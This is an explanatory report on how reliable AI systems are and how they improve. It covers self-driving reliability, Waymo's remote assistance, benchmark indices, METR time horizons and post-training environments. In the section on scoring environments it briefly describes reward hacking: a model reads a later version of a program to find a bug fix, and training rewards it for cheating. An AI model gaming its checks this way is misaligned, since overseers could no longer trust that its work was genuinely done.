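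The failure rate then falls exponentially with work. Under a power law, each nine would take a fixed multiple of the work needed for the one before. The table compares Karpathy's version with a power law in which that multiple is ten, counting the work for the first nine as one unit.

| Nines | Total work if each nine costs the same | Total work if each costs ten times the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
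| 2 | 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 3 | 111 |
| 4 | 4 | 1,111 |
| 5 | 5 | 11,111 |

*The March of Nines*, a post on technology writer Kevin Kelly's blog, The Technium, calls the equal-cost version "workplace folklore" and adds that some technologists report a tenfold increase. Kelly says this is because doing more of the same doesn't produce the next nine. A company that wants to raise its website's availability from 99.9% to 99.99% needs new backup systems, monitoring and work habits.

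Dolgov apparently holds the tenfold view. According to Summify's *Waymo Co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov*, a machine-made summary of one of his talks, he said that a working demonstration is at best 1% of the work and that each further nine takes about ten times as much effort. The two figures are roughly consistent. If the demonstration is the first nine and the product needs three, the demonstration is one part in 111 of the work, or 0.9%. If every nine took the same effort, a demonstration could be 1% of the work only for a product that needed a hundred nines.

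The demonstration was a larger share of the work when measured in years. Google's self-driving project took about a year and a half to reach its first goals, which included driving ten routes without human intervention. It took about 15 years to build a service that provides half a million trips a week.

Karpathy and Dolgov could both be right if Karpathy is describing time and Dolgov is describing resources. If each nine takes ten times as much data and computing as the last, and the amount a company can use grows tenfold every two years, the company would gain one nine every two years. This applies Sutton's argument about cheaper computing to reliability. Engineers making repairs by hand couldn't keep that pace, because they can't do ten times as much work every two years. If nines do get that much harder, a steady pace would therefore require general methods to do most of the extra work.

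Neither man gave measurements, and Karpathy wasn't sure how many nines his team had achieved. The number of nines also depends on whether failures are counted per ride or per mile. Waymo's cars drive about ten miles for each ride they provide, so one failure per 1,000 rides is three nines per ride but four nines per mile. Kelly estimates that human drivers achieve six nines per mile in avoiding crashes with injuries and eight in avoiding deaths.

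General models have made the first nine of reliability much easier to reach. Dolgov told Collison that developers can take an existing vision-language model and train it to produce paths for a car instead of text. Waymo did this in a research system called EMMA. He said such a system drives "pretty darn well" in normal conditions but is orders of magnitude short of what a driverless car needs. It might be good enough for driver assistance, which needs far fewer nines. As models improve, more companies will be able to give impressive demonstrations, so a demonstration will be even weaker evidence that a product is close.

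### What edge cases cost software companies

For *Taming the Tail* (2020), Martin Casado and Matt Bornstein of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz asked dozens of machine learning teams why AI companies made less money than ordinary software companies. They reported that edge cases were much of the reason. Models did well on common inputs and badly on rare ones, so developers kept collecting data and retraining. By their anecdotal estimate, developing an AI application could cost three to five times as much as developing ordinary software.

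Extra data also became less useful. Casado and Bornstein wrote that at some point a developer may need ten times as much data to get a twofold improvement. If that means half as many failures, then adding one more nine of reliability, which means cutting failures to a tenth, would need about 2,000 times as much data. They described the improvement as subjective, though, so this figure is only a rough indication.

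Their examples differ in how widely one model could be used. A music streaming company needed a separate playlist model for each country, and companies that analysed factory floors often built one for each customer or assembly line. In those businesses, a new customer could take nearly as much work as the last. But a marketing start-up combined thousands of customer-specific models into one that was much cheaper to retrain. Another team had seven models that wrote product descriptions for categories such as furniture, fashion and cars, and merged them into a shared design that was twice as accurate.

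The internet company Cloudflare settled on an approach between one general method and case-by-case engineering to detect bots, which are automated visitors to websites. One model couldn't do this well at scale, because hundreds of kinds of bot behaved differently. Engineers eventually found that six or seven models, each for a broad category, were enough. They had to understand bots to find those categories, but they didn't have to work on each kind separately.

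This account is now mainly of historical interest. It covers companies that trained fairly narrow models on labelled examples, and Casado and Bornstein noted that few companies then relied heavily on large pre-trained language models. They were also investors describing what they had heard, rather than researchers with a representative sample.

*The Economic Case for Generative AI and Foundation Models* (Casado and Wang, 2023) later described how such companies could get stuck. In its hypothetical example, a start-up's AI handles 80% of common cases and employees handle the rest. Investors want growth, so the company hires more employees instead of working on the difficult cases. By the time it looks for larger investments, it has built its whole organisation around those employees and can't easily change. It grows quickly at first, but its profit margins stay low.

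### The people behind driverless cars

Remote assistance could leave driverless taxi companies in the same position. Karpathy suspected that instead of removing drivers, these companies had "moved them to somewhere where you can't see them", though he said he knew nothing specific about Waymo. Kelly wrote that Waymo still needed one remote worker per car.

Waymo's own figures are very different. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one person for every 43 cars, though some of those cars would have been parked or charging. Waymo's cars drove over four million miles a week. If they averaged 20 miles an hour, about 1,200 were moving at any moment, or 17 for each person on duty.

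The figures also put an upper limit on the average help per ride. With seventy people on duty at all times, the staff work 11,760 hours a week. Divided among 400,000 rides, that is less than two minutes per ride, including time spent waiting for requests. A human driver would have spent about half an hour.

| Arrangement | Moving cars per person on duty | Driving labour saved |
|---|---|---|
| A safety driver in every car | 1 | None |
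| One remote operator for three cars | 3 | 67% |
| Waymo in February 2026, at an assumed 20 mph | 17 | 94% |
| One remote worker for 100 cars | 100 | 99% |

Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles, according to Human Progress, but have since relaxed the rule.

In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo said its remote staff check whether a car is empty or clean, answer questions about a confusing scene, or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car keeps driving while it waits and can reject the advice. Waymo said that in the vast majority of cases, the car resolves the problem before anyone answers. A more experienced team in the US deals with collisions, police and towing. Tesla described a bigger role in its letter, saying its remote staff can drive a car directly as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles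 an hour.

This arrangement avoids both obstacles that Wentworth described. The car handles anything urgent, such as braking to avoid a collision, so a person has a few seconds to respond. The person also needs little context to answer a question like whether a school bus has its signals on.

However, the car has to recognise when it needs help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it meets something it can't handle on one trip in a hundred, and asks for help in 99% of those cases. If remote staff always answer correctly, only one trip in 10,000 goes wrong. The staff have raised the success rate from 99% to 99.99% without making the car better at driving. But if the car recognises only half of its problems, one trip in 200 still goes wrong, however good the staff are. The Waymo car that detected deep water in San Antonio and drove in anyway needed better judgement more than remote help. Remote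 staff also make mistakes, as one did with the school bus in Austin.

Outsiders can't tell how much the cars depend on this help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, states that Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox all refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. Waymo argued that the number of requests isn't important because cars resolve most of them alone. That objection is reasonable, but Markey had also asked how often human input changed the car's plan, and Waymo didn't give a figure for that either. Staffing levels don't settle the question, because if an answer takes ten seconds, the staff on duty would have had time for about ten requests per ride.

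Waymo says its cars make fewer requests per mile than they used to. This would be easy to check if Waymo published new staffing figures. Herger (2026) reports in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* that the fleet had grown to between 4,000 and 4,500 cars by October. If staffing had grown in proportion, about 100 people would be on duty.

Driverless taxis also need other workers. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* reports that Waymo's depots each have about 70 workers, who park and charge the cars, collect data, fix technical problems and clean up after passengers. If Waymo had just one depot in each of the 14 cities Jalopnik counted, it would need nearly 1,000 depot workers, or one for every four cars. Taxi drivers often do some of this work themselves, so removing the driver saves less than the driver's full wage.

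Remote assistance therefore weakens the claim that automation is worth little until it is complete. Waymo still needs one person for every 17 moving cars, but it already saves most of the driving labour. Raising that ratio to 100 cars per person would save only about another five percentage points. But a company can have one person cover 17 cars only once the cars handle emergencies alone and rarely need help, and Waymo took many years to reach that point. For Waymo, further gains in reliability now matter less for saving labour than for preventing accidents and keeping its permits.

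### Products that tolerate errors

Many AI products are useful with far fewer nines because checking their work is cheap. Suppose a person would need time T to do a task and time c to check the AI's answer. The AI is right with probability p, and if it is wrong, the person does the task from scratch. Then

average time with AI = c + (1 − p) × T

If checking the AI's work takes a tenth as long as doing the task and the AI is right 60% of the time, the person needs only half as long as before. In Wentworth's original example, a self-driving car, supervising takes as long as driving, so a car that is right 99% of the time saves no time.

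Casado and Wang thought that foundation models had changed the economics of AI partly for this reason. In 2023, the most common uses were companionship and creative work such as pictures and stories, neither of which has a strict standard of correctness. In other uses, such as writing software, the user checks the output and asks for changes, so the company doesn't have to pay people to do it. One model could also serve many markets, including education, law and games.

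One estimate found that a computer could generate an image in about a second for a tenth of a cent, while a designer would take an hour and cost at least $100, making AI 100,000 times cheaper. The estimate leaves out the time a person spends describing the picture and choosing a good one. If someone paid $100 an hour spends ten minutes choosing from 50 images, the picture costs about $17. That is still a large saving, but it makes AI about six times cheaper than the designer, not 100,000 times.

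The success of these products is good evidence that one general model can be useful for many tasks. It is much weaker evidence that general models have overcome the long tail, because many of the products succeeded in areas where rare failures don't matter much. Casado and Wang used self-driving cars as an extreme example of the long-tail problem.

The same technology can need to be much more reliable in some uses than in others. Karpathy contrasted casual programming with software that companies rely on. A mistake in a program written for fun is easy to tolerate, but a security flaw in a company's system could expose the personal data of millions of people. Checking company software is also harder, since a reviewer can miss a flaw in code that seems to work. The formula above assumes that the person catches every mistake, so it overstates the saving in such cases.

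Longer tasks can also require each step to be more reliable. By the same calculation as for the mortgage conditions, an AI system that has to take 100 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time completes the whole task without an error only 37% of the time. A system that can notice and correct its own mistakes will do better.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued that AI could greatly accelerate science and technology. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he wrote that the weakest part of this argument was the possibility that AI might automate 99% of research but leave some tasks that slow everything else down, such as running experiments or getting regulatory approval.

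How much this matters depends on how long the remaining tasks take. If they take 1% of a project's time, automating everything else could make the project up to 100 times faster. If waiting for experiments and permits takes 30% of the time, the project can become at most 3.3 times faster, however quickly AI does the rest.

Karnofsky replied that AI wouldn't have to automate the whole economy. Fully automating a few activities, such as making computers, solar panels and robots, might be enough for explosive growth, because each would help produce more of the others. He acknowledged that he hadn't shown how to automate even these without some steps having to wait for people or experiments.

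## Whether capabilities rise together

Slow remaining steps would matter much less if AI became able to do every kind of work at about the same time. Many forecasters assume something close to this. They argue that all useful abilities improve at similar rates as developers scale up their models, so one trend line is enough to forecast the rest. This is a stronger claim than saying that every ability improves. AI could get better at both mathematics and bookkeeping every year but improve ten times as fast at mathematics, and a forecast of its bookkeeping ability based on mathematics contests would then be badly wrong.

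Researchers need a common scale to compare rates of progress, because a gain of ten percentage points on an easy test isn't the same amount of progress as it is on a very hard one.

### One scale for 41 tests

The research organisation Epoch AI has built such a scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from results on 41 *benchmarks*, or standard tests of AI models. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI assumes that

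expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is a slope that determines how sharply scores rise as models pass that difficulty. A model should score 50% when C equals D. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from the scores, without using release dates or computing power. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

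A single capability number can explain scores that rise at different rates on different benchmarks. For example, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty, about 145. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

The index assumes a single general ability, so it can't prove that one exists. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind it, puts every model and benchmark on one scale and aims for the simplest possible statistical framework. The evidence has to come from how well real scores fit that scale, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that they fit well. In another analysis, Epoch AI measured how similarly benchmarks rank models, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated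 orders. The median across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs within a category such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

Epoch AI calculated from data up to August 2026 that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Models that don't reason before answering improved by 6 points a year. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the lead with a score of 166 after its release in September 2026. When the index launched, five points roughly matched a doubling in the length of task that models could complete, according to Epoch AI. If that still holds, 14 points a year means a doubling about every four months.

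The speed-up in 2024 favours the general-method view. Epoch AI found that the index began to grow 90% faster in April and task length 40% faster in October. Reasoning is a broad change in method that seems to have raised scores on many tests at once. But laboratories also began to put more effort into reinforcement learning around then, so some of the gain may come from practice tasks they built for particular fields.

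### How analysts extract a common factor

People who believe in one general ability often cite *principal component analysis*. The analyst makes a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models. This sum is the first component. The analyst calculates how much of the table's variation it explains, then repeats the search on the remaining variation.

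The answer depends on how strongly the benchmarks correlate. If n benchmarks vary equally and every pair has the same correlation r, which is zero or more, then

share of variation in the first component = (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n

With 20 benchmarks, the share is 5% if they are unrelated, 52.5% if r is 0.5, and 100% if they move in perfect step.

In Epoch AI's data, the first component accounts for about half of the variation. Its weights are all positive and fairly similar, so it is close to a plain average of all the scores. Among the main benchmarks, the weights run from 0.19 for the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Psychologists find much the same in people. Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a general factor typically accounts for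 40% to 60% of the variation.

Epoch AI also found a second, much smaller component, which barely passed the test for being more than chance. Models score high on it if they are good at operating computers but bad at video and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI identified this pattern with Claude. The five models with the highest scores were all Anthropic's, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's.

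The remaining components looked like noise. This is weaker evidence for a single ability than it sounds, because a skill that only one benchmark measures can't form a large component, even if it develops independently of other skills. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores with a weighted average from the five most similar models, which probably makes the data look more orderly than they are.

### A common factor without a common ability

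Epoch AI's post describes two worlds in which benchmark scores would look about the same. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate. Developers have to improve each one separately, and they do so because customers want them all.

Case-by-case engineering can produce a common factor in test scores simply because the scores all rise over time. Suppose a company has one team working on chemistry and another on spreadsheets. The teams share nothing, and each raises its own score by 10 points a year. Individual models deviate from these two trends by about 3 points, at random and independently. The chemistry and spreadsheet scores would have a correlation of 0.96 among models released evenly over five years, but only 0.19 among models released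 evenly over half a year.

Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own correlations. Some benchmarks include models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Comparisons between models of about the same age are more useful.

The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that in 2023 Burnell and colleagues found three factors in language models (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found only one. According to the blog, such an analysis needs a set of tests broad enough to cover all the relevant abilities, and psychologists took decades to develop such tests for people.

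AI tests are far from that. Epoch AI prefers widely used benchmarks, which are also the ones developers have most reason to train for. A field in which every model scores close to zero contributes almost nothing to the factor, because the scores barely vary. Some designers leave out fields on purpose. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. The researchers excluded government and real estate because they wanted to track the fields where frontier models will have most impact. That suits their purpose, but a common factor computed from tests like this can't show which fields are lagging.

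### Differences between fields

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that separate indices for mathematics and software can't show whether the two improve at the same rate, because the method scales both to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. They can only show whether a particular model is unusually good or bad at a field compared with other models.

GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. At 14 points a year, that six-point gap equals about five months of progress. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software engineering, although its general score was two points lower than Astra's. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude had been relatively strong in software engineering. Claude's weakness in mathematics may be disappearing, since the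 mathematics scores of two models from early 2026, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, were within a point of their general scores.

A developer's priorities affect what its models do well, as one would expect if progress came from case-by-case engineering, but in mathematics and software the difference amounts to months of progress rather than years. This may not be typical of other fields, because programs can check most answers in these two and every leading laboratory works hard on both.

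In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of jobs. They took more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of occupations and collected over 60,000 ratings of AI output by people experienced in the work. They found little sign of "crashing waves", or abrupt jumps in narrow groups of tasks, and concluded that AI mostly improves continuously and broadly, like a rising tide. This is probably the best evidence that capabilities rise together outside mathematics and code. But they chose text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, so the finding may not hold for work that involves drawings, machines or long projects.

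### Whole paid projects

The Remote Labor Index tests some of that work with 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. An AI system gets the client's brief and must deliver the finished work. Human judges compare it with a paid professional's work, and the *automation rate* is the share of projects in which the AI's version is at least as good, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

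The best automation rate rose from 2.5% when the test launched in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026 (Import AI, 2026), or from about six projects to nearly 40. The rate counts every project equally, though the projects vary a lot in size. Scale AI, which helped create the test, gives a median of about 11.5 hours and $200 per project. The whole set took over 6,000 hours, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts its value at $144,000, so the average project is 25 hours and $600. Some projects must be far larger than most, so a system that completes 16% of the projects could complete a smaller share of their total value.

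The 16% completion rate for freelance projects is low, but a rough calculation using the formula behind the ECI suggests that the projects are harder than most tests and that AI is improving at them at an ordinary pace. The rate rose from 2.5% to 16.1% while the best ECI score rose from about 150 to 162. That gives a slope of about 0.17, which is between WeirdML's 0.08 and ARC-AGI's 0.21. If the slope stays the same, a model at GPT-6 Astra's level should complete about a quarter of the projects, and the leading model should reach half in spring 2027. One can always draw such a curve through two points, so testing it will require later results.

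Even a very high score wouldn't mean that AI could do freelancers' jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed this test and two similar ones. They expected progress on the tests to correlate with real usefulness, but the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. A freelancer also has to find out what a client wants, which these tasks already specify.

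Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that led the ECI, Epoch AI's average of dozens of tests, in November 2026. So a model can have the highest average score and still not be good enough to replace an employee.

### Computers, robots and repeated attempts

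In tests of computer use, a model operates ordinary software through the screen. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on one such test, OSWorld 2.0, and took about 40 minutes per task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic measured its Claude Fable 5.2 at 89.3% on the newer OSWorld 2.1. The model scored 51.4% on another test, AutomationBench. One test may be harder than the other, so these two scores don't show that Fable 5.2's abilities are uneven.

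Robotics is a good place to look for unplanned gains because language models learn mostly from text and pictures. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tests them by having them control robot arms in its laboratory, and it was already preparing harder tasks when it published its 2026 results. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports scores of 79 for GPT-6.2 Astra, 78 for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol and 75 for Claude Fable 5.2. The models that lead in knowledge and reasoning therefore also do well at controlling robots, though outsiders don't know how much robot material their developers used in training.

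Artificial Analysis (2026) has also designed a test in which a model controls a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. The model practises each task five times, keeps only the notes and code it has written, and is then tested in ten new scenes. This is closer to learning on the job, a known weakness of AI systems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) presented results from a complex board game which suggested that AI systems struggle to learn from experience.

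Robots have also started to do real factory work. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. At that rate, if a part arrived every ten seconds, someone would still have to deal with a failure about every four minutes.

Most benchmarks report average success, which doesn't show whether a system would succeed again on the same task. An exception is AA-AnalystAgent, in which a model answers questions from real spreadsheets and reports. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A system could get this result by answering each question correctly 91% of the time and making random mistakes (0.91^5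 is about 0.625), or by always getting the same 62.5% of the questions right and always failing the rest. A user could catch most of the first system's mistakes by running it several times and comparing the answers, but this wouldn't help with the second system.

GPT-6.2 Astra also shows that some abilities can improve between versions while others don't. It gained five points over GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's general index. Kan and colleagues ranked it first overall but called it bad at software engineering, which was also GPT-6 Astra's relative weakness. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a November 2026 review on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, describes the model as solving extremely hard problems but often misjudging what the user wants, a fault the reviewer had thought was in the past. The evidence is one reviewer's opinion and a selection of other people's reactions,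 but no benchmark in the usual indices measures that kind of judgement well, so a decline could easily go unnoticed.

### Task length and reliability

The best-known forecasts of AI progress use the *time horizon*, a measure from the research organisation METR. METR timed skilled people on software tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. It then fitted a curve relating the agents' success rate to the time people took. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

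The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a very simple explanation for these curves. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need. Success then declines like a radioactive material:

chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. Setting the chance of success to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, t = h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32 × h. The same formula gives the horizon for any other level of reliability.

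METR's result for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was a poor match. The model's 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original set of tasks.

| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon, if the failure rate is constant | Prediction for Opus 4.5 | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | (starting point) | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 0.32 | 1 h 33 min | 27 min |
| 90% | 0.15 | 44 min | |
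| 99% | 0.014 | 4 min | |

Opus 4.5's measured 80% horizon was only 0.09 times its 50% horizon. With a constant failure rate, it would have failed about 6% of 27-minute tasks, but on METR's curve it fails 20%. Some of the mismatch may be measurement error. METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, and at the bottom of that range the ratio would be 0.25.

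In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord later changed his mind and accepted new analysis showing that the chance of failure probably falls as a task goes on. Agents therefore do better than his first model predicted on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

A long tail could produce this pattern. Suppose that 16% of tasks at every length contain something the agent can't do, and that on the rest it has a constant chance of failing each minute. An agent that has worked for an hour without failing is then less likely to be on one of the impossible tasks, so its average chance of failing in the next minute is lower. In this example, the 80% horizon is 0.09 times the 50% horizon, the same ratio as for Opus 4.5. There is no 90% horizon, because the agent fails 16% of even the shortest tasks. This can't be the whole explanation, since METR had already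 found in 2025 that models completed nearly all tasks that take a person less than four minutes. But it shows how the 50% horizon can rise while the agent keeps failing some fairly short tasks.

METR's newer measurements are harder to use. METR put the 50% horizon at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and in March 2026 it corrected an assumption in its method that had raised recent values by up to 20%. For the most capable models, any ratio between the two horizons would therefore depend on a 50% figure that METR considers unreliable.

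Reliability has still improved quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months, or growing about sevenfold a year. If that trend holds, the 80% horizon would grow from 27 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes in a little over 14 months, and agents could do a task 80% of the time about a year after they could first do it half the time. However, these are software tasks with clear scores, and 80% is below the 90% that makes up the first of the nines Karpathy counted at Tesla.

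### Is AI in general like a driverless car?

Self-driving cars needed many more nines of reliability than that, and Karpathy expects something similar for other kinds of AI. Patel raised several objections in their October 2025 interview.

One explanation for why self-driving cars took so long is that failures are so serious. By Patel's figures, a human driver makes a serious mistake about once in seven years, and a coding agent held to this standard would be much harder to release. Karpathy agreed that failure is less serious in many other jobs, but not in serious software. An agent that works as fast as 100 programmers does seven years of work in under a month, so even at one disaster per seven years of human work, it would cause about one a month. However, most of an agent's mistakes do less lasting harm than a car crash, because people can test a program before using it.

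Patel also argued that the car companies had spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which general models now provide with almost no extra work. If so, bringing AI into a new kind of work should be more like taking a working driverless car to a new city than inventing one. Karpathy wasn't sure how much general models really provide without extra work, because language models still have many gaps. The evidence from cars partly supports both views. With models like Waymo's EMMA, developers can reach the first nine of reliability with little effort, but not the rest. Hong similarly found at Epoch AI that models know an enormous amount but still don't do the work to an employee's standard.

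Response time is a clearer difference. A car often has to act within a second, using its onboard computer. An office agent can spend 40 minutes on a task, as GPT-6 Astra does on OSWorld, and can check its work or start again. Extra reasoning helped language models with rare versions of familiar tasks, so agents should be able to handle some edge cases that the same model would fail to handle in a car. An agent that gets stuck can also wait for help without blocking a road.

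The breadth of the task makes automation harder in some ways and easier in others. Karpathy pointed out that driving is only one of thousands of things people do, and he thought software engineering had more "surface area", meaning more places where something can go wrong. But a company that sells office software can choose which tasks its AI will do, while a self-driving taxi has to handle whatever it meets during a trip, such as a fire engine. A better general model also helps with all the tasks at once, whereas better braking helps only with driving.

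The comparison with cars therefore fits best where a system acts alone, mistakes are serious and nobody would notice them in time, as in running a hospital's computer network. It fits badly where people can easily check the work, as with drafts or programs.

Some people have based forecasts on it. Casado and Bornstein warned about AI companies' profits in 2020, but by 2023 Casado no longer applied that warning to products whose users tolerate errors. Karpathy made a more ambitious forecast. Partly because of what he had seen at Tesla, he expected that agents would need about a decade before they could work like employees.

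Only a little over a year of that decade has passed. Hong's finding that no model met an employee's standard in November 2026 is consistent with the ten-year forecast. But coding agents improved faster than the forecaster had expected. He dismissed them in the interview, then wrote in February 2026 that they had basically started to work in December. If the Remote Labor Index does reach 50% in 2027, ten years will look too long for self-contained projects, though not necessarily for jobs where someone must first work out what the project should be.

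## How much hand work goes into frontier models, and who does it

Coding agents may have improved faster than Karpathy expected because developers gave them so much practice. AI labs now buy or build practice tasks for software engineering, spreadsheets, law and many other kinds of work. Frontier models are the product of case-by-case engineering on a very large scale if practice improves only the tasks it covers, but the practice is more like extra data for a general method if it also improves performance on other tasks.

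### After the general training run

A laboratory first trains a network to predict an enormous amount of text, using the same method whatever the text is about. The work then becomes more specific. Experts write good answers for the network to imitate, and engineers build reinforcement learning environments for it to practise in. Engineers also write the harness, the software that gives the finished model tools, memory and instructions.

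Developers call this later stage *post-training*. *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, a November 2026 ChinaTalk article about American companies that sell training data to Chinese laboratories, attributes all the improvement between closely related models, such as Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, to post-training, because they share one general training run. If so, much recent progress came from the stage that needs the most hand work. But laboratories have also put far more computing into this stage, so the gains aren't due to hand work alone.

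### One environment, step by step

For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at laboratories and at start-ups that build environments. One of their examples is a copy of Excel in which the model has to make a table of revenue by region. Training on it works roughly like this:

1. Engineers build a working copy of the spreadsheet program and load it with raw sales data.
2. A task writer adds the instruction and a correct finished table.
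3. The model attempts the task many times, say 64. It can click on cells, type formulas and open menus.
4. A checking program compares each result with the correct table and gives it 1 or 0.
5. The training procedure adjusts the network so that it becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts.

In a simple version of a common procedure, the size and direction of the adjustment depend on

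score of this attempt − average score of all attempts at the task

If four of the 64 attempts succeed, the average is about 0.06. Each success then counts for +0.94 and each failure for −0.06. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, every difference is zero and the network learns nothing. The chance of getting a useful mixture depends on how good the model already is:

| Success rate on the task | Chance that 64 attempts include both successes and failures |
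|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% |
| 2% | 73% |
| 50% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 47% |
| 99.9% | 6% |

Several people told Barber and Denain that they want tasks on which the model already succeeds at least 2% or 3% of the time. Developers therefore need tasks with a range of difficulty, so that easier ones prepare the model for harder ones. One person suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. That makes sense for teaching new skills, but it leaves the model well short of even 90% reliability. Continuing to train on the same task becomes inefficient, as the bottom row shows, because a model that fails once in a thousand attempts rarely produces a failure to learn from. The model may still become more reliable at a dropped task if harder tasks include it as a step.

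Scoring is often the hardest part to build. A model that has to fix a bug may find the answer by looking at a later version of the same program, and training would then reward it for cheating. Builders said preventing this takes many rounds of work. A slide presentation has no single correct answer, so a vendor might hire management consultants and designers to write a detailed marking guide. The guide has to specify what good slides look like, but it doesn't need to include rules for making them.

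### Who does the work, and what it costs

The laboratories' own staff build some of the environments. Specialised start-ups build others, as do data companies such as Mercor, Surge AI and Turing, which can quickly recruit lawyers, doctors and bankers. Software companies also help with environments based on their own products, because they know where users run into trouble.

The practice worlds can be elaborate. WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces to Train the Next Generation*, which summarises a report in The Atlantic, describes a pillow manufacturer that Turing invented, with accounts, staff reviews and office gossip. Another environment contains more than 100 fictional documents from a wrongful-death lawsuit against a care home.

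Barber and Denain heard that a task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product like Slack can cost around $300,000, though it can support hundreds of tasks. The computing used to train on a task may cost more than the task itself. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480. If the laboratory uses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. Mechanize sells environments and uses this calculation to argue that laboratories should pay more for good ones. A laboratory that runs its own model may pay much less than $15 per million tokens.

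Total spending is harder to establish. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the investment firm Wing VC, puts Anthropic's annual spending in the tens of millions of dollars. The larger figure was only under discussion, but the two are still too far apart for either to be very useful.

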